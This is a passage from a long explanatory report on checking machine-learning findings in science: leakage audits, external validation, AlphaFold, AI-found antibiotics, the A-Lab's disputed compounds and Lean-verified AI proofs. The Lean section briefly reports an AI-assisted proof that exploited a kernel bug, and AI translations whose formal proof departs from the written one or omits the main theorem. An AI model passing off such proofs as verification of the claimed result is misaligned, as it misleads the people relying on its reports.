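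Twenty of the 41 reviews give both the number of papers examined and the number affected. Their totals add up to 560 affected papers out of 1,014, or 55 percent. The rates range from 18 of 122 papers in one neuroimaging review to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging.

These reviews do not show that half of all machine-learning papers contain leakage, because people tend to review a field when they suspect something is wrong with it. But most of the reviewers read only the papers, so they would have missed errors that appear only in the code. Kapoor and Narayanan present their count as a lower bound on the number of affected papers and do not estimate a rate. An affected paper's conclusion may still be true, since leakage undermines only the evidence for it.

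### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan also tested whether findings still hold once the errors are corrected. They chose civil war prediction, which uses facts such as a country's income, poverty rate and form of government. Several papers had reported that complex models, such as random forests (which combine many decision trees), far outperformed logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that political scientists have used for decades.

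Their search turned up 124 papers. Only 12 of these predicted civil war, tested the model on separate data and provided complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and these were the only four that claimed complex models were better. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, which can carry information from one to the other. Two more had misused a data set whose missing values had already been filled in, and the fourth used proxies for the outcome as inputs. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the other, their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

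All four papers had appeared in leading journals. According to Princeton University, nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers, because the evidence was in the code.

Nine of the 12 papers also compared models without any measure of uncertainty, which is a problem when numbers are small. Blair and Sambanis, for example, tested a model on data that contained only 11 outbreaks of civil war. They reported an AUC of 0.85, but Kapoor and Narayanan calculated that the 95 percent interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and that the model was not significantly better than the models it was compared with.

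As a remedy, Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet" of 21 questions. Researchers would have to argue that their test data were separate from the training data, that every input was legitimate and that the test cases represent the cases they make claims about. The sheet would have exposed the errors in all four papers if the researchers had answered correctly. Others can confirm the answers only if they have the code and data. In a 2025 comment in *Nature*, *Why an overreliance on AI-driven modelling is bad for science*, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that without clear protocols for catching errors, AI's growing role in science could do more harm than good.

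### COVID-19 on chest scans

In 2020, researchers wrote hundreds of papers on models that detect COVID-19, or predict its course, from chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for such papers published or posted between January 1 and October 3 of that year. They found 2,212, of which 415 looked relevant from the title and abstract. They read these in full and rejected those that described their methods too poorly to assess, which left 61 papers, or 62 in the version published in 2021. They concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

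Of the 61 papers reviewed in the preprint, 54 had a high risk of bias in their choice of patients, inputs, outcomes or analysis. Some teams used children as the comparison group for patients with COVID-19, so a model could do well by telling children from adults. Others used public collections to which anyone could contribute images, with no way of knowing whether the patients had the disease. Only 13 papers reported external validation, and in one of those the supposedly external collection included the images used for training.

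Before this stage, Roberts and colleagues had excluded 215 of the 254 deep-learning papers for leaving out required information, most often how the team had chosen its final model. Without that explanation, readers can't tell how many models the team tried.

Roberts and colleagues judged the papers against checklists and did not run the models on new patients, so their verdict is about the evidence more than the models, and a few of the models may have worked. But networks of this kind did much worse when DeGrave and colleagues tested them at new hospitals. Papers written in the first months of a pandemic are likely to be worse than average.

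### A cancer test built on missing microbes

In 2020 Poore and colleagues reported in *Nature* that 32 of 33 types of cancer had a distinctive microbial signature. They looked for DNA from bacteria and viruses in 17,625 samples from the Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of genetic data from tumours. Most of their models distinguished cancers with 95 to 100 percent accuracy.

Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) report in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* that they became suspicious because the models relied on organisms nobody had reported in humans, including species that live only in the ocean or in extreme environments. When they went back to the original data, they found two separate errors, either of which was enough to invalidate the result.

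One error inflated the counts of bacteria. Sequencing machines produce short DNA sequences called reads, and nearly all the reads from a tumour are human. Poore and colleagues set aside the reads already matched to the human genome, but an average of at least 1.4 million human reads per sample remained. They then compared the remaining reads with a database of microbes that did not include the human genome. Many bacterial genomes in such databases contain fragments of mislabelled human DNA, so human reads matched them and were counted as bacterial. In bladder cancer samples, Poore and colleagues counted an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads per sample, while Gihawi and colleagues counted 36.

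The other error was leakage. Poore and colleagues had adjusted the counts to remove differences unrelated to cancer, such as those between batches of samples. The adjustment gave samples of the same cancer type nearly identical values that other samples seldom had. For example, none of the 79 samples of one adrenal cancer contained any reads from Hepandensovirus, a virus that infects shrimp. After the adjustment, 71 of them had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples in the whole collection had a value that low. The virus became the most important input in the model for that cancer.

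Gihawi and colleagues then selected samples and microbes for which every original count was zero, so these counts contained no information about cancer. But when they ran the original code on the adjusted values for these entries, the resulting classifiers for 32 cancer types had a median sensitivity (the share of true cases identified) of 94 percent and a median specificity (the share of other cases correctly rejected) of 90 percent. Fourteen of the 32 classifiers did at least as well as the published versions.

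Testing on held-out adjusted samples could not have revealed this, because those samples carried the same artificial values. Allen's method of altering the data would probably have missed it for the same reason. A list of the models' most important inputs did help, but only because someone who read it knew which organisms live in people. In Brodie's terms, a partial explanation of the models led to a failure of verification.

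Poore's group defended its conclusions in a further paper in February 2024. *Nature* retracted the original on June 26, 2024, with the agreement of all its authors, after expert reviewers confirmed that some findings were affected and the corresponding conclusions were no longer supported. By then other papers had cited it 610 times and it had helped launch a start-up, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024). Gihawi and colleagues list more than a dozen studies that had reused the data.

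Part of the idea was right. A Johns Hopkins re-analysis of 5,734 samples, described in ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome*, found far less microbial DNA than the retracted paper had, but did find microbes with established links to cancer, such as the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. Dohlman, Mjelle and Wood (2026), in *Biodiversity and biogeography of the multi-kingdom cancer microbiome*, report on 16,369 tumour genomes from a British project. They could not distinguish the microbial signal from background contamination in most cancer types, but they found communities of bacteria, fungi and viruses in tumours of the mouth and digestive tract.

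### Schizophrenia treatment across five trials

A model can also fail on new data even when nobody has made a mistake. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues tested whether models could predict which patients with schizophrenia would go into remission within four weeks of starting treatment. They used five randomised trials of antipsychotic drugs, with 1,513 patients who had the necessary data. All five trials used the same diagnosis and symptom scale, and the same company funded them. The models received 217 inputs, including psychiatric history, current symptoms and blood tests. The team registered its study design and testing approach in advance.

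The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of remissions and the share of non-remissions that a model predicts correctly. Random guessing would score 0.50 on average.

| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy | Results significantly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients used for training | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
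| Patients from a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from one trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

The main models were a form of regression, but random forests produced the same pattern.

The models seemed to beat guessing by 0.22, but 0.12 of that disappeared when Chekroud and colleagues tested held-out patients from the same trial, and another 0.06 when they tested patients from a different trial. The first drop was twice as large as the second, although they stress the failure to transfer between trials. The held-out results alone were reason to expect little from these models.

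They offer three possible reasons for the failure to transfer. The patients may have differed too much between trials, since one trial enrolled teenagers and another older adults. The data may have lacked what matters most, such as patients' social circumstances. Or outcomes may depend on features shared by everyone in a trial, such as how it recruited people. A model trained on one trial can't learn the effect of something that never varies there, just as the kidney model couldn't learn what a urine-test order means at a hospital that orders the test for everyone.

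The result covers only one disease, which is notoriously variable, so it doesn't show that clinical models in general drop to chance-level performance in new settings.

### How often anyone tests a model elsewhere

*An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (Alpers and Westphal, 2026) provides the newest and broadest count. It identified 4,354 publications from 2025 that developed or tested a clinical prediction model, with or without machine learning. Of these, 604 (13.9 percent) described an attempt at external validation in their abstracts, the highest share for any year since 2001, the first year counted.

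A program made this count by searching for keywords. Alpers and Westphal read 90 papers from 2021 that appeared to include external validation and found that 19 percent mentioned it only as future work. If the same was true in 2025, the real share was closer to 11 percent, although the search may also have missed some papers.

Reviews of narrower subjects report rates above and below this figure. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, the rate was 20 of 264 studies, or 7.6 percent. *Machine Learning, Large Language Models, and Multimodal AI*, a review of work on rare diseases in children, reports 25.9 percent. For models that analyse surgical data, *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) found that 19.6 percent of papers at a major 2023 conference tested on a different kind of data, such as images from another centre. For another 26.1 percent,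 it was impossible to tell whether they had.

Studies also define external validation differently. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* reports that 7 of 40 studies of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, included external validation. Five of the seven used later patients from the same institution, and only two used patients from elsewhere.

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that warn of sudden deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 (14.7 percent) included a test at a new hospital. In those tests, the AUC fell by 0.037 on average and by more than 0.05 in about half the cases, though in a few it rose. Most of these models clearly retained some predictive value. But 83 percent of the validated studies used two American databases, MIMIC and eICU,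 and 36 of the 84 used no other data. Success in those 36 studies shows only that a model can transfer between these two well-known databases.

### The spread of prediction

The amount of work to check is growing quickly. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, searched the titles and abstracts of publications from 1990 to 2025 for 255 machine-learning techniques and found 4.9 million papers. They classified the techniques by purpose, separating inference, which aims to understand what produces an outcome, from prediction, which aims only to estimate it. Their main examples of inference are linear and logistic regression, while prediction includes neural networks.

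Since about 2015, the use of deep learning has grown faster than the scientific literature in every domain. In the health and social sciences, where researchers had long expected models to be interpretable, the use of regression has grown more slowly than the literature. Méndez Isla and colleagues describe two waves. Until 2021, researchers mostly trained opaque networks on their own data and could at least report how they trained them. Since 2022, the use of commercial language models has grown fastest, and researchers control only the prompt.

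The classification is rough. Researchers sometimes use logistic regression purely to predict, as several of the COVID-19 teams did, and they may no longer mention a routine method in an abstract. The counts also don't show how researchers regard their results. For example, someone can use a neural network to find candidates and then study each one in the laboratory. Scientists could report in a survey how often they rely on patterns they don't understand, but there seems to be no recent survey on this.

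### Unchecked and uncheckable findings

The people who found these problems used ordinary methods. Kapoor and Narayanan read code, Gihawi and colleagues compared sequencing reads with the human genome, and Chekroud and colleagues ran finished models on patients from other trials. Nobody had to work out what a network had learned. These findings could be checked, although nobody had done so before. The delay is a serious criticism of how researchers and journals work, but it does not support the claim that such findings cannot be validated.

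Leakage also affects interpretable models such as logistic regression, though Kapoor and Narayanan found that complex models picked up the false patterns more easily in the civil war data.

For 38 of the 61 COVID-19 papers, Roberts and colleagues could not judge whether the inputs were biased, because a network had extracted its own features from the images and nobody knew what those features were. The reviewers could still assess the patients, outcomes and analysis.

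Brodie could reply that all this shows only how to refute a finding. An audit that finds no errors is much weaker evidence than one that finds some. Kapoor and Narayanan found no errors in eight of the 12 civil war papers, which doesn't establish that those papers are right about what leads to war. But passing an audit doesn't establish that a conventional study is right either, and scientists still trust a study that has passed more than one that nobody has examined.

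### What audits miss

The choice of papers biases these audits in both directions. Reviewers look where they expect problems, which raises the failure rate, but they can examine only what researchers disclose. The civil war audit included only papers with complete code and data, and the COVID-19 review only papers that described their methods adequately, so reviewers did not examine the least transparent work in detail. Only 13 of the 61 COVID-19 papers came with published code.

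None of these audits examined a comparison group of conventional studies in the same way. Research using traditional statistics also has a reproducibility crisis, so the figures can't show whether machine learning has made science less reliable.

Audits also tend to miss flaws that every available data set shares, such as a testing habit common to doctors everywhere.

Some errors are visible only to a specialist. *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences* (2026) describes how de Crécy-Lagard, who had the relevant expertise, found hundreds of errors in a paper that had used AI to predict what enzymes do. Of the supposedly new results, 135 were already in UniProt, a public database of proteins. The model had also assigned the same narrow function to 12 different enzymes, and had predicted that the bacterium *E. coli* has an enzyme for making mycothiol, a substance it doesn't make. She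 contacted the researchers and the journal and put together a team to write a rebuttal, but several rejections delayed it.

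## How four kinds of machine-derived finding were checked

De Crécy-Lagard could see that the enzyme predictions were wrong because biologists had already studied many of those enzymes. Whether anyone can check a machine-derived finding depends largely on what else people know or can measure, which varies greatly between protein structures, antibiotics, new materials and mathematical proofs. Researchers have examined at least one prominent finding of each kind closely enough to show what a check can establish.

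### AlphaFold's blind test

A protein's shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts this shape as coordinates for the atoms. Its network is opaque, as Brodie stresses, but biologists can compare the coordinates with a measured structure.

The best-known comparison is CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994. The organisers ask laboratories for the sequences of proteins whose structures they have measured, or soon will, but have not published. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements. This prevents the most obvious kinds of leakage, because the answers aren't in any database while the teams are training their models. Teams also can't test many models against the answers and report only the best. AlphaFold's developers, Jumper and colleagues (2021), reported that its median error in backbone position in the 2020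 round, CASP14, was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 ångströms apart.

### Predictions compared with X-ray data

*AlphaFold two years on* (2024) describes CASP14 as initial evidence that researchers must keep supplementing as new measurements arrive. One of the larger follow-up tests used a difficulty in X-ray crystallography. A detector records the brightness of each X-ray diffracted by a protein crystal, but not its phase, which is how far its waves are shifted relative to the others. Crystallographers need both to map the electrons in the crystal, so they often borrow phases from a similar protein whose structure they know. This technique, called molecular replacement, works only if the borrowed structure closely resembles the real one.

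Thomas Terwilliger's group took 215 recent structures whose phases crystallographers had obtained by additional experiments, probably because no known structure was similar enough. The group instead started from AlphaFold's predictions and repeatedly refined them against the X-ray data. This produced at least partly correct structures for 187 of the 215 (87 percent), according to *Recent methods from statistical inference and machine learning to improve integrative modeling* (2024). A badly wrong prediction would have supplied wrong phases and led to a meaningless map, so the X-ray data could have exposed it.

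In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) used the same benchmark for a stricter test, measuring how well the original predictions matched the maps. The average correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.56 for AlphaFold's predictions and 0.86 for the models crystallographers had built from the data. The maps came from the automated process that started with AlphaFold's predictions, so any bias in them should have favoured AlphaFold.

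The median distance between a predicted backbone and the measured one was 1.0 ångström. Many predictions matched the maps very closely, but others had parts of the protein at the wrong angle to each other or misplaced the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone. These details matter to a chemist designing a drug to fit a pocket in the protein. Terwilliger and colleagues concluded that the predictions speed up experiments but do not replace them.

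### Confidence scores and known failures

AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the distances to nearby atoms will match a measured structure. This score is also a prediction, so researchers can test it in the same way. In the comparison with the 215 structures, higher scores went with better agreement, although some regions with very high scores still disagreed with the maps.

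AlphaFold's confidence scores matter because a public database contains more than 200 million of its predictions, and laboratories will never measure most of those proteins. A biologist who relies on one of these predicted structures assumes that it is about as accurate as predictions with similar scores for proteins that laboratories have measured.

That assumption is weaker for some proteins than for others. *Resurgence of magnetic resonance techniques in the era of AlphaFold*, a review of laboratory methods that complement AlphaFold, lists several weaknesses in its predictions. Proteins embedded in cell membranes are still difficult to predict. For a protein that switches between shapes, AlphaFold usually returns only the lowest-energy shape. It also sometimes makes proteins look too rigid, because most of its training structures came from crystals.

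*Inverse problems with experiment-guided AlphaFold* (2025) traces this last problem to the goal of predicting one most probable structure. The training structures are models that people fitted to data averaged over trillions of molecules, and the averaging blurs the parts that move. Testing AlphaFold on more crystals will not fully reveal the error, since those proteins are packed in the same way, but magnetic resonance methods can, because they measure distances between atoms without needing a crystal.

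AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind introduced in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and to small molecules such as drugs. Its developers reported that it can produce false but plausible-looking structure in regions that have no fixed shape. Neither version explains how a protein folds.

### Halicin and the value of testing bad candidates

A laboratory can test a possible antibiotic by adding it to bacteria and seeing whether they grow. Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, first did this with 2,335 molecules and the bacterium *E. coli*. They trained a network on the results and used it to score other molecules by how likely they were to stop growth. They then tested some of those molecules in the laboratory:

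| Molecules tested | Number tested | Stopped growth | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 2,335 | 120 | 5% |
| Highest scores in a library of 6,111 drugs and drug candidates | 99 | 51 | 52% |
| Lowest scores in the same library | 63 | 2 | 3% |
| Selected from 107 million molecules in an online database | 23 | 8 | 35% |

The second row would be hard to interpret without the third. If half of the low-scoring molecules had also worked, the network's scores would have been no help in choosing molecules.

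One of the 51 was halicin, which researchers had earlier studied as a possible diabetes drug. Its structure differs from those of existing antibiotics, and it cured mice infected with a strain of bacteria that resists many drugs. The network's output did not explain why halicin scored highly. Bacteria need protons to flow across their membranes for energy, and the researchers found in the laboratory that halicin disrupts this flow. That finding does not show why the network scored halicin highly, but the evidence that halicin kills bacteria does not depend on knowing how it works or why it scored well.

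### Enterololin's predicted target

With a more recent antibiotic, the model and the laboratory swapped roles. *Discovery and artificial intelligence-guided mechanistic elucidation of a narrow-spectrum antibiotic* describes enterololin, which acts against a type of *E. coli* common in people with inflammatory bowel disease. Stokes's group at McMaster University tested 10,747 molecules on these bacteria in the laboratory, so no model had to predict which ones would work. According to *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials*, the group then filtered the results by molecular weight and other chemical properties until it arrived at enterololin. These filters also removed molecules that had stopped growth, so one in 10,747 is not a hit rate that can be compared with halicin's.

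The model's contribution was an explanation of how the drug works. DiffDock, a program from Regina Barzilay's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), predicts where a small molecule will bind to a protein. It predicted that enterololin binds to LolCDE, a group of proteins that helps move fatty proteins called lipoproteins to the outer membrane of the bacterium. The researchers tested this in three ways, which MIT's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria* describes:

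- They grew *E. coli* in the presence of the drug until resistant mutants appeared, and found that the mutations were in the genes for LolCDE.
- They measured which genes the bacteria switched on or off when exposed to the drug.
- They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make bacteria produce less of the suspected target.

All three pointed to lipoprotein transport. The mutants are especially good evidence because the researchers did not choose where the mutations would occur. *E. coli* has more than 4,000 genes, and if DiffDock's predicted target had been wrong, the resistant bacteria would most likely have had mutations elsewhere.

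*Researchers discover new antibiotic for IBD* (Dillon, 2025), McMaster's announcement, presented this as possibly the first time such a model had correctly predicted how a new drug works. The prediction may have been less surprising than that suggests. According to the review, Stokes's group had already found an antibiotic that acts on the Lol pathway and was looking for more, so a knowledgeable chemist might have guessed the same target. This doesn't weaken the evidence from the mutants. One correct prediction also can't show how often DiffDock is right. Its practical benefit was to save time. In MIT Jameel Clinic's *AI is taking on antibiotic resistance. Here's how*, Denise Catacutan of Stokes's group says it let the team "narrow down our experimental pipeline".

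These tests cannot show whether enterololin is safe and effective in people. Chemists already knew that it inhibits Bub1, a protein human cells use when they divide, so its effects on human cells will need particular attention.

### The A-Lab's new compounds

In the antibiotic studies, people ran the tests and judged the results. In November 2023, researchers at Berkeley described in *Nature* a robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, that did nearly all of this itself. Their paper, originally called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 it attempted in 17 days. The targets were crystals that physicists had calculated to be stable. Algorithms trained on published recipes proposed ingredients, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other algorithms used X-ray measurements to decide whether the target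 had formed. With some human help, the total rose to 43.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through all 43 and concluded that none was new. The A-Lab's researchers had classed 36 of them as full successes, meaning that the target made up more than half of the powder. Leeman and colleagues found at least one problem with 35 of the 36, and several with some of them:

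| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the X-ray pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted | 24 |
| Chemists had already reported the compound | 3 |

### How the automated reading of X-ray patterns went wrong

A powder scatters X-rays most strongly at angles that depend on the distances between its layers of atoms, which produces a pattern of peaks. To identify a compound, a chemist proposes a structure, calculates the peaks it should produce, and adjusts details such as the spacing of the atoms until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. This procedure, called Rietveld refinement, can be run on any proposed structure and finds the best version of it, but it can't rule out that a different structure would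 fit better.

A chemist has to try candidates other than the target, including the starting ingredients and any known compounds that might form from them. Leeman and colleagues object that the A-Lab's analysis was mostly aimed at confirming its target. In half of the claimed successes, the fit was so poor that it often missed strong peaks.

The most common problem involves disorder. Every element in the predicted crystals had its own set of positions, but in many real crystals two metals share the same positions at random. The database that supplied the targets contained no disordered compounds, partly because simulating them takes a lot of computation. It could therefore list an ordered crystal as unknown even though chemists had long known a disordered version made of the same elements.

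One of the targets, Mg₃NiO₄, was an ordered crystal of magnesium, nickel and oxygen. The order should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern has none. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide also mix in any proportion, and chemists have studied these mixtures for many years. The width of the crystal's repeating unit changes roughly in line with the proportions. It is 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide, 4.172 for pure nickel oxide and 4.203 for the A-Lab's sample. The sample's width is therefore about a quarter of the way from that of magnesium oxide to that of nickel oxide, as expected for a random mixture of three parts magnesium to one part nickel.

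In other cases, X-rays could not have shown whether the target crystal had been made. Another target contained tin and antimony in separate positions, but these elements are neighbours in the periodic table and scatter X-rays almost identically. The ordered crystal therefore has nearly the same X-ray pattern as a disordered one known since the 1980s.

Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they do not claim their own fits are definitive. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley group, posted more data in December 2023 to support the original identifications. According to Chemistry World, he also said a human could analyse the samples better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

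In a later *Author Correction* in *Nature*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The original paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". They re-analysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the work. The re-analysis confirmed the platform's conclusion for 36 of the 40 reported successes and was inconclusive for the other four. They also dropped one compound that had mistakenly been in the training data.

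The correction withdraws the claim that attracted the most attention, but it doesn't fully resolve the argument over what was in the powders. The Berkeley researchers had better data than their critics, but when two structures have almost the same X-ray pattern, reanalyzing the pattern can't show which one is present. Determining that requires a different kind of measurement. Ceder and others have since developed a program that compares several hypotheses for each pattern, which addresses one of the main criticisms.

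Every compound had been tested in an experiment, so the analysis had outside measurements, but it gave too little attention to rival explanations.

### What a Lean check certifies

A theorem is a claim about what follows from certain axioms, so checking its proof requires no measurements. Lean, the proof-checking program behind many of the results that OpenAI released in October 2026, treats a statement as a description of what its proof must produce. For example, a proof of "if A is true, then A and A are both true" is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a pair containing two copies of it. Lean's kernel, a relatively small program that applies a fixed set of rules, confirms that the function returns such a pair. Longer proofs combine millions of such steps. The kernel checks them in the same way whether they came from a professor, a language model or a random search, so nobody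 has to trust or understand the source.

Accepting a Lean proof still requires trusting the kernel. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance and which Lean accepted. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the proof exploited a bug in the kernel, and that Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a report. Other programmers have written independent kernels, and a proof that passes several of them is safer because they are unlikely to share the same bug. One of these, nanoda, did not have this bug but had recently had a different one. Lean's release notes (2026) warn that a single proof could exploit separate bugs in two kernels, though this would be very unlikely unless someone did it deliberately.

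A more ordinary risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives an example. A careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem states that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still accept it as a properly written statement, though nobody could prove it. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) shows that the AI company Anthropic's proof avoids this mistake by requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous than a false one, because Lean will accept a proof of it, whereas people will notice a false statement when every attempt to prove it fails.

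Even a correct statement may not be the one readers care about. Buzzard counts about 290 results in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. For a paper on Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, the code proves only one of the paper's corollaries.

The written proof may also differ from the one that Lean checked. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite, and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean succeeds once the kernel accepts the result, and it may replace a faulty step with a different argument. The kernel's acceptance then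 supports the formal theorem but not the written proof.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

The Aaronson–Ambainis proof of November 2026 had a Lean certificate and was also read by people. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether a quantum computer could answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. They reduced this to a question about polynomials. If a quantum computer looks at a string of bits T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in those bits of degree at most 2T.

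PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example polynomial 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, where each x is a bit, 0 or 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes the value by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. According to the conjecture, if the value of such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit has a substantial influence, however many bits there are.

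An ordinary computer can use this to imitate the quantum one. It reads the most influential bit, substitutes its value into the polynomial and repeats with the polynomial that remains. When no influential bit is left, the probability of a yes hardly depends on the unread bits, so the computer can estimate that probability without reading them. For most inputs, the number of bits it has to read grows only as a fixed power of T.

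In 2019, Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in a 19-page paper. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson wrote that he had not yet studied the proof carefully but that it looked very approachable and clear. The proof was wrong. A research system at the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI), running an unreleased Anthropic model, later produced a complete proof on the third day, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. Four researchers who had proved a special case a few months earlier then read the proof and wrote a shorter version for other experts.

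In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he has not yet understood the proof. He believes it because it has a Lean certificate and because experts have gone through it. The certificate alone would have been enough to establish that the theorem is true, provided that the formal statement is right. The experts also explained which earlier ideas the proof combines and how they fit together, and other mathematicians can build on that explanation.

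Another result, the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in OpenAI's release, was for a while verified but not understood, in the terms that Heidari and Mohseni propose. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly better approximations than existing methods provide are out of practical reach. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had understood this proof or almost any of the others. His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, told him it read like the work of someone on psychedelics.

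### Errors in the classification of finite simple groups

Machine checking can also test proofs that people have long accepted. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. About 100 mathematicians proved, over several decades and roughly 15,000 pages, that every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups.

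In October 2026 the company Axiom Math published a version that Lean had checked. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote its 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most of the errors this exposed in the published work were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but that 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) explains that the theorem's 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is still true, and Axiom supplied a new proof.

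For 40 years, mathematicians relied on an argument that contained a false step, even though they could read it line by line. Brodie contrasts opaque trained models with methods that experts can follow, but experts can miss errors even in an argument they can follow.

The definitions are a weak point of the formal version. Lean's standard library doesn't yet define most of the sporadic groups, so the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that they are right, because if a mistake had left a real group off the list, the theorem would have been false and the agents could not have proved it. This reasoning is good but incomplete, because an overly broad definition would make the theorem easier to prove. Someone still has to read the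 5,600 lines, though that is a much smaller job than reading 43 million.

### What made the checks possible, and what they cost

Antibiotics were the easiest to check, at least at first, because a laboratory can find out overnight whether bacteria grow. Measuring a protein's structure can take months or longer, but AlphaFold's developers could use structures that other laboratories had measured for their own purposes. The A-Lab's X-ray measurements were quick, but interpreting them properly took a team of chemists who knew which compounds already existed. In mathematics, the kernel checks the proof, and most of the work is in writing the proof in Lean and running it. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he could confirm the proof only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

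Like the audits, these checks required knowledge of the subject but not an explanation of any neural network. A crystallographer knew why a bad prediction would produce a bad map, and a chemist knew that metals often share positions in a crystal.

The kidney model is harder to check than any of these, because no other laboratory has already measured the answers and no rules exist for deriving them. In the near term, the kidney team can list the other possible explanations and look for evidence that would distinguish between them, as the A-Lab's researchers should have done.

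These well-known cases are also not a random sample. AlphaFold and halicin became famous because they succeeded, and the A-Lab drew expert critics because *Nature* had published a startling claim. A model that proposed 50 useless antibiotics would probably never appear in a journal, and researchers may never re-analyse a routine claim about an ordinary material. A success rate is meaningful only if the failures are recorded too. CASP comes close to this because assessors score every prediction a team submits, as does the halicin study, which reported that 48 of its 99 best candidates did not work.

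## Unexplained models in medicine and weather forecasting

The researchers who tested halicin could discard the 48 failed candidates before any patient took them. Hospitals have often adopted predictive models after much less testing, and doctors act on the models' output every day. The effect on patients depends on both a model's accuracy and how doctors respond to it.

### The Epic sepsis model

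Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's reaction to an infection. Early antibiotics save lives, so hospitals want to know which patients are about to develop it. Epic Systems supplies software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, and in 2018 it released a proprietary model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

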